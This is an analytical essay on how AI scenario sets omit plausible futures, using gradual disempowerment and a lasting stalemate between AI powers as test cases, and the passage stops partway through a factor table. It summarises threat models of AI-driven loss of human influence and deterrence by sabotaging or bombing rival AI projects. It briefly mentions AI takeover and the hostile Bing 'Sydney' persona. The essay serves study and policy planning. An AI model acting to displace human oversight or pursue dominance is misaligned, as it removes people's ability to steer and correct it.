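# Blind spots in AI scenario sets: how futures get left out and how to test for it

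## What a scenario set is and when an omission counts as a blind spot

Scenario planning is a way to prepare decisions when the future is uncertain. Planners write several different accounts of the future and ask how a plan would fare in each. Military strategists began doing this in the 1950s, and oil companies adopted the method in the late 1960s. Governments, institutes and forecasters now publish small sets of scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) that officials can use to test their policies.

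Each of these accounts is a scenario, a description of a path the future could take or a state it could end in, with no claim that it is likely. A scenario set is the few scenarios that a team publishes together, for use together. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement than the field's complaints of confusion would suggest. A scenario concerns the future and forces outside the planner's own organisation. It is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. That last property matters most here, because a single scenario does not show what range of futures its writers had in mind.

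A forecaster, by contrast, commits to what will probably happen. Pierre Wack, who ran scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are so often right. Wack (1985) explained in *Scenarios* that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they go wrong at turning points, when a good forecast would be most useful. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

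A scenario set is also more than a forecast with a high and a low case. Wack criticized sets that only put oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, because a manager learns nothing from them about why the price would move. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common division of scenarios by the question they address: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. The sets discussed here mostly address what can happen.

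### From nuclear war to the oil embargo

The strategist Herman Kahn brought the word "scenario" into planning at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. By one account that Spaniol and Rowland retell, the humorist Leo Rosten proposed it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked its emphasis on storytelling over forecasting. Kahn later extended the approach from nuclear war to society at large. In *Toward the Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) projected thirteen long-running trends, including urbanisation and population growth, into a future they called "surprise-free". They then described a "standard world" that fitted this projection and several "canonical variations". They still presented these as the likely worlds of the future, so they had not yet fully broken with forecasting. Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission behind the volume,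 argued for describing several futures because a single projection may be wrong and because a fixation on one picture may close off paths that society would prefer.

That same year Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took part in an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archives. By September 1972 Shell's planners had six scenarios to show top management, grouped in two families. In the three A scenarios, an oil supply disruption arrived in 1975, when a price agreement with the producing countries came up for renegotiation. Private enterprise solved the problem in one, governments solved it in another, and nobody did in the third. The actual embargo came earlier, in the autumn of 1973. In the B scenarios, enough oil somehow kept flowing. The planners wrote these largely to show managers how much would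 have to go right for that to happen.

Management writers later told this as the story of a company that foresaw the embargo, which *Ghost in a Shell* treats as myth-making. By Wack's own account, the date was about two years off, and no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after they saw them. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) also point out in *Polyscene* that the scenarios were about producers' revenues and oil supply and included no war. But the set did include scarce and expensive oil, the condition that managers had to plan for.

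### Why sets stay small

Wack later called his six scenarios of 1972 "far too many". In his second article of 1985, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, he recalled hearing a well-known futurist present another set of six, which he judged beautifully written but "impenetrable". The work involved also limits how many scenarios planners can use. When Shell's French company tried out four, its planners found that giving each the detail of a normal plan would almost quadruple their work.

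Most teams therefore stop somewhere between three and six. Abdelwahed and colleagues report that workshops usually yield three to five stories. Four is especially common because of the two-axis matrix, in which planners cross the extremes of two uncertain features and write one story for each quadrant. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, credit a 1991 book by Peter Schwartz with making that method popular. So the size of a set reflects how much attention its readers have and how much time its writers have, not how many importantly different futures there are.

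### The production line

Techniques vary a good deal, but most teams go through something like these steps.

1. Choose the question and the time horizon. In the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK government's set, the question is how AI could develop by 2030.
2. List the factors. A factor is an uncertain feature of the future, such as the speed of AI progress, that can differ from one scenario to the next. Planners also call factors drivers or critical uncertainties.
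3. Pick the few that count, usually those that the team judges both highly important and highly uncertain.
4. Combine their levels. A combination is one choice of level for every factor: fast progress, weak security and high adoption, say. The number climbs quickly. Five factors with two levels each give 32 combinations, and six factors with three levels each give 729.
5. Discard the combinations that look inconsistent or implausible.
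6. Select a handful of the survivors. The UK team, building its first set in 2023, went from 32 combinations to 13 and then to five.
7. Write the stories. Most methods offer little guidance here, as Bishop, Hines and Collins observed in *The current state of scenario development* (2007); their attention goes to the logic underneath.

Planners judge scenarios by fairly standard criteria. Abdelwahed and colleagues list four for a single scenario: it should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision, and challenging to what the organisation expects. Only one criterion applies to the set as a whole, which is that its scenarios should differ in structure and not be variations on one base case. This criterion is weaker than it sounds, because five stories about a race between AI powers can differ sharply in who wins and what the winner does, and still leave out every future in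 which nobody wins. None of the five criteria measures set coverage, which is how much of the range of plausible, relevant futures the set represents.

### How a future goes missing

A future can be left out because nobody listed the factor it depends on. Shell again provides an example. In a discussion printed in *Toward the Year 2000*, the scientist Roger Revelle told Kahn and the other members of the commission that the air would hold about 25% more carbon dioxide in 2000 than in 1900, and that the resulting warming might be a few tenths of a degree or three or four degrees. The factor was in print in the year Shell's planners went to Kahn to learn the method. Yet *Ghost in a Shell* reports that Shell's scenario archives contain almost no mention of the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and concludes that the planners did not use scenarios to discuss atmospheric carbon dioxide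 until the late 1980s.

In other cases, the team lists all the factors but rules out a combination of them, often rightly. One of Shell's B scenarios needed huge oil finds in every province at once, producers willing to drain their reserves as consumers wished, and no war or accident in a system without spare capacity. The planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario and dropped it in 1973. At the same time they dropped another B scenario, in which about ten years of low growth kept oil demand within the available supply. Wack records that such low growth had seemed plausible in the downturn of 1971 but no longer did once signs of a boom appeared in 1972. One turn of the business cycle had changed the planners' judgment about a whole decade.

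A combination can also pass the screening and still not be developed into a scenario. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate scenario planning with a simplified, partly invented version of Shell's exercise, which has two factors: whether the oil cartel holds together and whether the region stays at peace. They work through two of the four outcomes and set the others aside, saying that an analyst would find them less insightful. One of these is a united cartel in a peaceful region, which, they note, was the surprise-free projection of the time.

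A future dropped in this way may still appear in another scenario, as a sentence or a paragraph in a story with a different ending. The Government Office for Science explains that each of its narratives concentrates on the most pressing issues within that future, to keep the narratives short and usable. Officials who test a policy against such a narrative will test it against the main story, and probably not against developments mentioned only in passing.

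An outsider can detect some of these routes more easily than others. If the team publishes its working papers, an outsider can find the combinations it discarded or didn't select. A factor the team never listed won't appear there, so somebody has to identify it from another source.

### When an omission is a blind spot

Every scenario set leaves out nearly all possible futures, so an omission is not a fault in itself. It is a blind spot when the missing future is plausible and matters to the decision, no scenario in the set represents it, and the publishers do not tell users that it is missing.

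A future is plausible if it could happen. Every scenario set leaves out some plausible futures, so relevance mostly determines which omissions count as blind spots. A future is relevant to a decision if a policy that does well in the published scenarios would do badly in it, or vice versa. The same omission may therefore be serious for a finance ministry and harmless for a transport planner.

Whether a scenario set represents a future depends much more on the conditions a policy would face there than on the details of the plot. Shell's 1972 set included a sudden oil shortage but no Arab-Israeli war. A refinery plan that could cope with the shortage in the scenario could also cope with the one that followed the war, so the missing war was not a blind spot in this sense.

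Disclosure has to be specific enough to act on. Users who are told only that a set is not exhaustive know that something is missing but not what to add. The Government Office for Science is more specific on one point. It states that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, but that high capability could coexist with low adoption. Readers who need that combination know to add it, so by this definition its omission is not a blind spot.

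Shell's omission of carbon dioxide comes close to meeting all four conditions. Revelle's range made serious warming plausible, and the archive barely mentions the subject, so it is unlikely to contain either a scenario about it or a warning that one was missing. The case is weaker on relevance, because Wack gives fifteen years as the typical time to pay off an oil facility, and a planner in 1972 could reasonably have thought the climate was not Shell's concern over that period. That excuse is harder to accept for studies that looked ahead to the year 2000.

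Two AI futures that could be blind spots are gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, and a lasting stalemate between AI powers.

### The objection that no set is exhaustive

Practitioners who are criticised for leaving out futures can reply that they never promised completeness. The Government Office for Science writes that its scenarios are not "intended to be exhaustive depictions of what will happen". There are good reasons for this position. A team can't write 729 stories or expect a minister to read them. Wack came to think that the real purpose of scenarios was to change how managers see the world, and a seventh scenario can undermine that purpose by making the other six harder to absorb. There is also no neutral selection to compare a set with. Barnett and colleagues quote an earlier scholar's remark that scenarios are "always selective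 and political".

For these reasons, a scenario set need not contain every future, but its users still need to know which important ones are missing. The UK scenarios are for stress-testing policies. Officials run a policy through each of the five futures, see where it fails and adapt it. If it works in all five, they would naturally conclude that it is robust across the plausible range of futures. That conclusion is sound only if the five scenarios represent that range, and a disclaimer about exhaustiveness in the introduction doesn't make them representative.

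A blind spot matters more when many users share one scenario set. In her foreword Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, hopes that departments will use the scenarios "as a shared baseline for cross-government thinking on the future of AI". Departments have already stress-tested policies against the 2023 set. Planning for the same worlds lets them compare results and avoid contradicting one another, but it also gives them the same gaps. If each department wrote its own scenarios, a future that one overlooked might be another's central case. The Government Office for Science encourages policy teams to develop narratives for their own sectors, but it asks them to start from the published worlds and work out what each would mean for their area. This adds detail to the five existing futures but is unlikely to produce a sixth.

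Such a gap can persist until the scenarios are revised. In 2026 the Government Office for Science added Augmented Growth, a scenario with "entirely new themes" in which AI progress continues, labour markets adapt and the economy booms. It did so to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Any department that had tested its policies against the earlier set had used one that contained no such scenario.

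## Two futures used as test cases: gradual disempowerment and lasting stalemate

Checking whether a scenario set leaves out a future requires a clear definition of that future. An oil embargo is easy to define, but gradual disempowerment and a lasting stalemate between AI powers are vaguer, and a reader looking for either can find traces of it in almost any story about AI. Some critics also doubt that either could happen, and an omission is a blind spot only if the missing future is plausible.

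### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path to AI catastrophe in which AI systems never seize control and nobody uses them as a weapon. Most stories of AI catastrophe include one of these events. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because none of the systems can run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than votes and boycotts to keep the systems serving people, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

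The economy is the simplest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is worth paying for. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. AI could take over those too, and then most of the money would no longer go to workers. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages first rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete, so rising wages early on would not show that the worry was mistaken.

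States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, tax their citizens little and are less answerable to them. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Automated police and armies would remove two further checks, since machines would not refuse orders and could help a government stop a revolt before it started.

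The argument about culture is less familiar. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread, and until now they could spread only through people. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems create, select and pass on much of culture. A small early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out much the same character in a model from another company.

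The three systems might correct one another, with the state regulating the market and the public restraining the state, but the market can also influence the other two. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Some remedies fix a problem in one system but create one in another. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can still buy things, but they now rely on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their taxes.

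Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, absolute and relative. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, with less crime and better public services, but have less and less say in where the economy and the state are going. Relative disempowerment is easier to miss in a scenario set because it looks like success by most of the usual measures.

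### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. Under the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A single superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly everything, usually causes them. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many different AI systems cause smaller disruptions that at first affect only parts of society. These disruptions make one another worse and wear down society's ability to recover, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

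Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, surveillance is everywhere, and fake content has made public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the chance to rebuild, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is so interconnected that a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed.

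Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh's work as a precursor, and later writers often group the two together. But Kasirzadeh's path makes society fragile and ends in a catastrophe that everyone would notice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, society no longer needs people, though it may stay robust. Including a slow build-up to a crash in a scenario set therefore does not cover gradual disempowerment.

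### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) develops the obvious objection, that people would fight back, into a full critique of both works. Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, credits them with bringing economics, politics and culture into a debate that had been mostly about machines, but objects that they still treat technology as the driving force and society as merely suffering its effects. In Jedlička's reading, feedback in these accounts always makes matters worse, and harm never provokes a reaction that limits it.

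Such a reaction would start with what people believe. Depositors who think a sound bank is failing can make it fail, and workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the cause. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. In England, textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and rural rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička notes that the workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. Society could split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and a resistance movement of people it has pushed aside.

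Countries would also diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers that may help it cope with the shock, China's Communist Party can control both the use of AI and public discussion of it, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary rules. Early choices can constrain later ones, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a long dispute over the width of railway tracks. Jedlička therefore expects many different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect a "global and permanent" loss. People's psychological reactions will differ too, with some growing attached to AI companions and defending them, and others feeling that AI restricts their freedom and rebelling.

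Jedlička derives from these mechanisms the idea of a social singularity, an upheaval that happens because people expect the technological singularity to be near. The technological singularity is a supposed threshold beyond which AI transforms the world, and the upheaval can come before it. If the upheaval is strong enough to stop or redirect AI development, the prediction of a technological singularity is self-defeating.

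*Gradual Disempowerment* appeared more than a year before this critique, but it already answers parts of it. Its treatment of revolt is brief, as Jedlička complains, but it does suggest that revolt might fail because automated security forces could anticipate it. It also addresses his point about diverging countries: if some hold back to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. The machine-breakers are an awkward precedent for Jedlička, who admits that their direct impact was often short-lived. Attachment to AI companions and a bloc of AI-loyalists would both make disempowerment more likely. It is also an exaggeration to say that the two works include no feedback that limits harm. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to show partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation,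 taxes on AI revenue and new democratic procedures, though they expect measures that merely limit AI's influence to be stopgaps.

Neither side estimates how quickly resistance would grow compared with how quickly people would lose their leverage. The timing matters because strikes and revolts work best while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. If people act on what they expect, as Jedlička argues, they may resist while they still have that power. But it may be too late if they wait until they feel the loss, and they would be more likely to wait if wages rose before falling. Competition between states is a reason to expect pressure everywhere, but it does not show that every country would give way, so the claim that the loss would be global and permanent is the weakest part of the argument.

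Gradual disempowerment remains plausible despite the critique, and Jedlička concedes that some paths "may indeed culminate in forms of disempowerment". Jedlička adds that events could follow the gradual course for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. A scenario set would need more futures to cover these possibilities, including one in which resistance succeeds. The definition of gradual disempowerment also should not require public passivity, because people could protest, lose and still go on losing influence.

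### What would hold AI powers in balance

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A world without one is multipolar. A lasting stalemate is a multipolar world in which the leading powers remain rivals and none can win.

A lasting stalemate requires that no power gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate all the others. The most direct way to prevent such a lead is for rival powers to have similar capabilities, and they are more likely to stay similar when methods spread quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for considerably less money than leading American models cost. It is hard to keep a large lead over a rival that can catch up for so little money. Bostrom also notes that it would be costly and risky for one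 nation to create a singleton by force while its opponents still had significant power.

Threats can help maintain a stalemate when capability is unequal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Each step risks a wider conflict, so states that expect this response have a reason not to try. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM is supposed to stop a rival from ever acquiring AI that would let it dominate.

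A balance could also rest on states having less to fear, since a country that expects to cope with coming second has less reason to attack the leader. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from the belief that drives the race: the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people in all areas) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without giving up technical progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

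These two routes to stability conflict, because MAIM depends on AI projects being vulnerable and resilience makes them less so. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if states learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, and the situation will become dangerously unstable. A power that wants a lasting balance would have to choose between leaving its data centres exposed and persuading its rival that a protected project is not a bid for dominance.

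### What would break it

A sudden lead is the clearest danger to a stalemate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would struggle to see one coming. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress may depend on new algorithms, which are harder to observe. R1 surprised senior US officials for roughly this reason. So the quick spread of methods helps sustain a stalemate by letting the weaker side catch up, but it also undermines one by making it harder for either side to know how advanced the other is.

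Secrecy makes this worse. Each side has good reason to hide its progress from saboteurs, and spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods. AI Frontiers describes two ways the United States could misjudge China. It might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing programme, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. Or it might not discover a new model design until it was too late. Since missing a real threat could be fatal, a nervous government would lean towards striking early, and its rival would know that. Accidents could set off the same chain of events, as botched spy missions nearly did during the Cold War.

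Sabotage also has to be effective. According to *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, such schemes rest on the assumption that outsiders can detect and interrupt a particular stage of AI progress, and that interrupting it prevents smarter-than-human systems. If the essential discoveries fit on a laptop, destroying a building may delay progress by only a few months.

Defenders of MAIM answer that these dangers do not come from their proposal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that building superintelligence gives states a reason for conflict and tempts them to sabotage one another with or without a deterrence policy, and that the policy makes this impulse more predictable. That is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but it does not show that the balance would last. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to continue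 for decades, so the best-known proposal for keeping AI powers in check does not describe a lasting stalemate. One that lasted would need more, such as resilience on both sides or a technology that had stopped producing large leads.

A stalemate between several superintelligent powers might not last. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that a second technological leap could give one of them the decisive advantage that the first leap didn't. The powers could also unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races. The longer the stalemate continues, the more opportunities there are for either to happen.

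All this makes a lasting stalemate fragile, but not implausible. Mutual assured destruction looked fragile too, and the superpowers avoided nuclear war for the four decades of the Cold War. Opinions differ on whether a stalemate would be welcome. A draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, considers a case in which each new AGI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, the chance that it shares those values is 10%. If ten independent AGIs coexist, the chance that at least one shares them is about 65%, although most of the ten probably won't. A government that expected a single winner would put all its effort into making that winner safe, while one that expected a stalemate would also have to plan for living alongside unsafe systems.

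### A close race is not a stalemate

Many scenarios describe two countries that are nearly level in AI, but this is not yet a stalemate because either might still pull ahead. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* distinguishes the unstable period, in which the relative power of nations shifts dramatically, from three stable outcomes that could follow it: one dominant power, several powers, or an existential catastrophe. The essay argues that the unstable period cannot last long, because it is implausible that several groups would hold a decisive advantage at different times without one of them using it to lock in control.

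A stalemate can begin while competition continues. The United States and the Soviet Union went on building weapons long after each could destroy the other, though getting ahead no longer decided the contest. The same could happen with AI if each new model brought some commercial or military benefit without bringing dominance. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) comes close to this picture by treating AI competition as both a sprint to build the most advanced systems and a marathon. In the marathon, countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing risk well makes a country stronger.

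One way to distinguish a race from a stalemate is to ask what would happen if one side doubled its effort. In a race that side might win, but in a stalemate its rivals would sabotage the project, copy the results or find that they could tolerate them. A scenario that stops in 2030 with the two sides level, and gives no such reason why extra effort would fail, describes an unfinished race, however long its writers expect the tie to last.

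A stalemate could also contribute to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states among the pressures to hand over decisions to AI, since a country that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't. A long standoff would sustain this pressure, which a clear victory by one side could ease. One scenario could therefore contain both futures.

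### Why both are hard to turn into scenarios

Scenario writers like to include a turning point. Shell's planners used an oil disruption, and Kasirzadeh's story relies on a blackout to bring the crisis to its peak. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any single event that a planner could put on a timeline. In a lasting stalemate, no decisive event occurs, and a writer has to explain why none happened in the tenth year or the twentieth.

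Gradual disempowerment and lasting stalemate both lack a clear ending. A race scenario ends when somebody wins, makes peace or loses control, so readers can see what earlier choices led to. A stalemate just continues. Gradual disempowerment arguably has a last stage, but by then the people in the story can no longer do much, so the scenario is a poor exercise for officials who want to know what to do.

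Because gradual disempowerment is slow, a scenario for 2030 may capture only its first few years, when the evidence is better tools, some lost jobs and perhaps higher wages. That evidence fits healthy growth equally well. Similarly, the first years of a stalemate look like a race.

Both futures also lack a central actor. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people can lose influence without any scheme by an AI or a tyrant, because companies, governments and individuals can bring this about by following their own incentives. In a stalemate, the balance depends on what each power believes about the others' intentions, secrets and defences. A team that organises its scenarios around one government's choices, or around how fast AI improves, can describe every relevant trend without combining them into either future.

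### Coding a scenario

Readers need to look for the same things to agree on whether a scenario contains one of these futures. Five conditions define gradual disempowerment.

| Condition | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replacement | AI does most of the work for which firms, media or government once needed people | AI tools that help people do their jobs |
| 2. Lost leverage | Institutions can disregard people's labour, spending, taxes or consent because they no longer need them | Mass unemployment that voters can still make a government address |
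| 3. No seizure of power | Influence drains away through many separate decisions | An AI takeover or a human coup |
| 4. Spillover | Lost influence in one area, such as the economy, weakens people's position in another, such as politics | Separate problems that happen to coincide |
| 5. Hard to reverse | Attempts to regain influence fail, or the story shows them becoming harder | A backlash that restores people's influence |

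A scenario that meets all five conditions contains gradual disempowerment fully. One that meets conditions 2 and 3 but not all of the others contains it partly, and one that fails either 2 or 3 does not contain it, because the central idea is that people lose leverage without anyone seizing power. People don't have to be poor or passive, and the loss doesn't have to be worldwide, since officials in a major country would have to plan for it even if it happened only there.

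A lasting stalemate has four conditions.

| Condition | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rival powers | At least two independent powers have advanced AI, and none can impose its will on the rest | One power far ahead of the others |
| 2. Mutual restraint | The story gives a reason why nobody can pull away, such as sabotage, fear of escalation, rapid copying, resilience or arms control | A close race that either side could win |
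| 3. No resolution | The powers are still separate and still rivals at the end | Victory, general war, or a merger under a common authority |
| 4. Duration | The balance lasts at least ten years, or the story explains why it would hold beyond its last page | A pause before the next attempt to win |

Again, a scenario has to meet every condition to contain the future fully. Conditions 1 and 2 are essential. A scenario that meets both but later ends in a merger partly contains a stalemate, while an unfinished race does not contain one at all. The ten-year threshold is arbitrary, but it is longer than two US presidential terms and leaves time for several generations of AI systems to test the balance. Scenarios with short horizons can qualify through the alternative in condition 4.

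For both futures, a condition counts only if it actually holds in the scenario's world, so a character's warning that people may lose control is not enough. A scenario that meets the conditions only in a side remark should be rated "partly" at most.

Kasirzadeh's story of 2040, for example, contains gradual disempowerment only partly and does not contain a lasting stalemate. AI has replaced much human labour, and displaced workers cannot secure the taxes that a basic income would require. No one seizes power, and economic and political troubles feed each other. But the story ends with institutions collapsing, whereas in gradual disempowerment they would carry on without people. Its world is also divided into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc, each with its own technology and finance. The story does not explain why neither bloc could pull ahead, and it ends with regional conflicts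 growing into larger wars. A reader who was counting mentions of rival AI powers might have mistaken this for a lasting stalemate.

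## Sets built on one or two axes, or on recurring story types

The quickest way to keep a scenario set small is to vary only one or two factors or start from a few familiar story types. Either choice determines much of what the set can contain before anyone writes a scenario. If the set lacks gradual disempowerment or a lasting stalemate, the axes or story types are the first place to look for the reason.

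### How a team builds a matrix

The two-axis matrix is the best-known shortcut. *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a standard procedure for it by Wright and Cairns. The team agrees on the issue and the timescale. Its members list driving forces, first alone and then together, and group related ones into clusters. For each cluster, they describe two extreme but plausible outcomes. They plot the clusters by impact and uncertainty and pick the two that score highest on both. Crossing the outcomes of these two gives four quadrants. The team then collects notes on what each quadrant would be like and splits into groups to write the stories, including the main events, their order, and who acts and why.

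By the time the team picks its axes, it has described two outcomes for every cluster. If it started with six clusters, two become the axes and the other four become notes inside the quadrants. In each quadrant, the writers give each leftover cluster whichever outcome seems to suit the story. They seldom ask what would happen there if the other outcome occurred.

An example from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) crosses the pace of technological adoption with social cohesion. Fast adoption with high cohesion produces "a thriving, inclusive digital society", while fast adoption with low cohesion produces technology elites and marginalised communities. Fast adoption and high cohesion could also describe a society where people are comfortable and get along well but have little influence left. A team that starts from the words "thriving" and "inclusive" is unlikely to write about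 that society.

Under Wright and Cairns's procedure, a third factor can become an axis only by replacing one of the first two. If the team finds one of the four quadrants implausible, it concludes that its axes are not independent, merges them into one and makes the next factor on the list the second axis. Roth and colleagues object that the procedure offers no way to add a third factor while keeping the other two.

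### Grid or frames

Researchers have called the 2×2 matrix the standard approach to scenario planning, but planners interpret it differently. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, contrast two interpretations, grid and frames, and find that views differ even within a single school.

On a two-axis grid, each axis is a scale for one factor. Every possible future has a position on the grid, and each scenario represents the region around it. Planners can use the grid to check a policy by locating the present on it, tracking how the world moves and seeing which region the policy was designed for. But the grid is complete only for those two factors. Four scenarios from its corners do not represent all possible futures, just as four people from the corners of a height-weight chart would not represent humanity, even though everyone has a position on the chart.

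Used as frames, the quadrants are four points of view for rethinking a problem. This use is closer to Wack's aim of changing how managers see the world. The axes also need to cover less, because a writer can add a third factor wherever it makes the story more instructive. But four points of view do not divide up a defined space, so nobody can say how much they leave out.

Ramirez and Wilkinson think the matrix looks simpler than it is, and want planners to choose openly between the interpretations. The choice affects what users can conclude. An official who calls a policy robust because it works in all four quadrants is treating the matrix as a grid, even if the team that built it only wanted to start a conversation.

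### Two matrices from late 2026

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) asks how the AI market might develop and what European governments should do about it. Gahntz builds the scenarios on two axes. One is commoditisation, or how interchangeable AI models become, and the other is how much capital it takes to build a competitive model.

| | Low capital barriers | High capital barriers |
|---|---|---|
| **Models interchangeable** | Generic AI: costs fall sharply and more companies catch up | Brent Crude AI: models are alike, but only very large companies can afford to produce them |
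| **Models not interchangeable** | Specialized Frontiers: lasting leads emerge in particular fields | Big AI: each generation needs more computing power, data and money than the last |

The axes fit the question well. They show, for instance, that only Big AI supports the assumptions behind the very high valuations of the leading AI companies. But the Specialized Frontiers quadrant is hard to classify. In it, general-purpose models become largely interchangeable and only specialised ones stay distinct. Gahntz places this world on the "not commoditised" side, but it could arguably go on either, because the axis combines two developments that can happen separately.

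Gahntz also finds that suppliers of chips and computing power win in every scenario. This may be true, but neither axis directly varies competition among those suppliers. A result that holds in all four quadrants is robust to changes in the two factors on the axes, but it might not hold if a third factor changed. Gahntz acknowledges limits in a section on what the scenarios "bracket out".

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) use a matrix to advise countries other than the United States and China. Its axes are the speed of AI progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. They acknowledge that the axes are not fully independent, since expensive scaling could produce both fast progress and a large gap. They also acknowledge that the world may move between quadrants.

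Chokepoint World, the scenario for fast progress and a large gap, shows how a story fills in factors that the axes leave open. In it, American systems pull rapidly ahead of Chinese ones, and Washington can restrict who uses them. But a large gap between the best systems and the cheap ones does not determine how many countries have the best. The same quadrant also includes a world that Chokepoint World does not describe, in which the United States and China are level with each other and both far ahead of everyone else. Middle powers would then have two suppliers to bargain with, and perhaps two great powers demanding loyalty.

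Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend that countries find leverage at chokepoints in the AI supply chain, which they consider valuable in almost every technological future. But in a stalemate kept going by sabotage, a country that makes an essential component could also become a target for whichever side wants to slow the other down. The recommendation might still be right, but the four quadrants don't include a case that would test it against that danger.

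### Four stories for sixty-four combinations

Suppose a foreign ministry wants AI scenarios for the next twenty years and lists six factors, each with two levels.

| Factor | One level | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Fast | Slow |
| Concentration of development | One power far ahead | Several powers about level |
| Work | AI replaces most workers | AI mostly assists them |
| Leverage | People lose influence over institutions step by step | They keep it |
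| Blocking | Rivals can stop a bid for dominance | They cannot |
| Persistence | Relations between the powers stay much the same for ten years | They change sooner |

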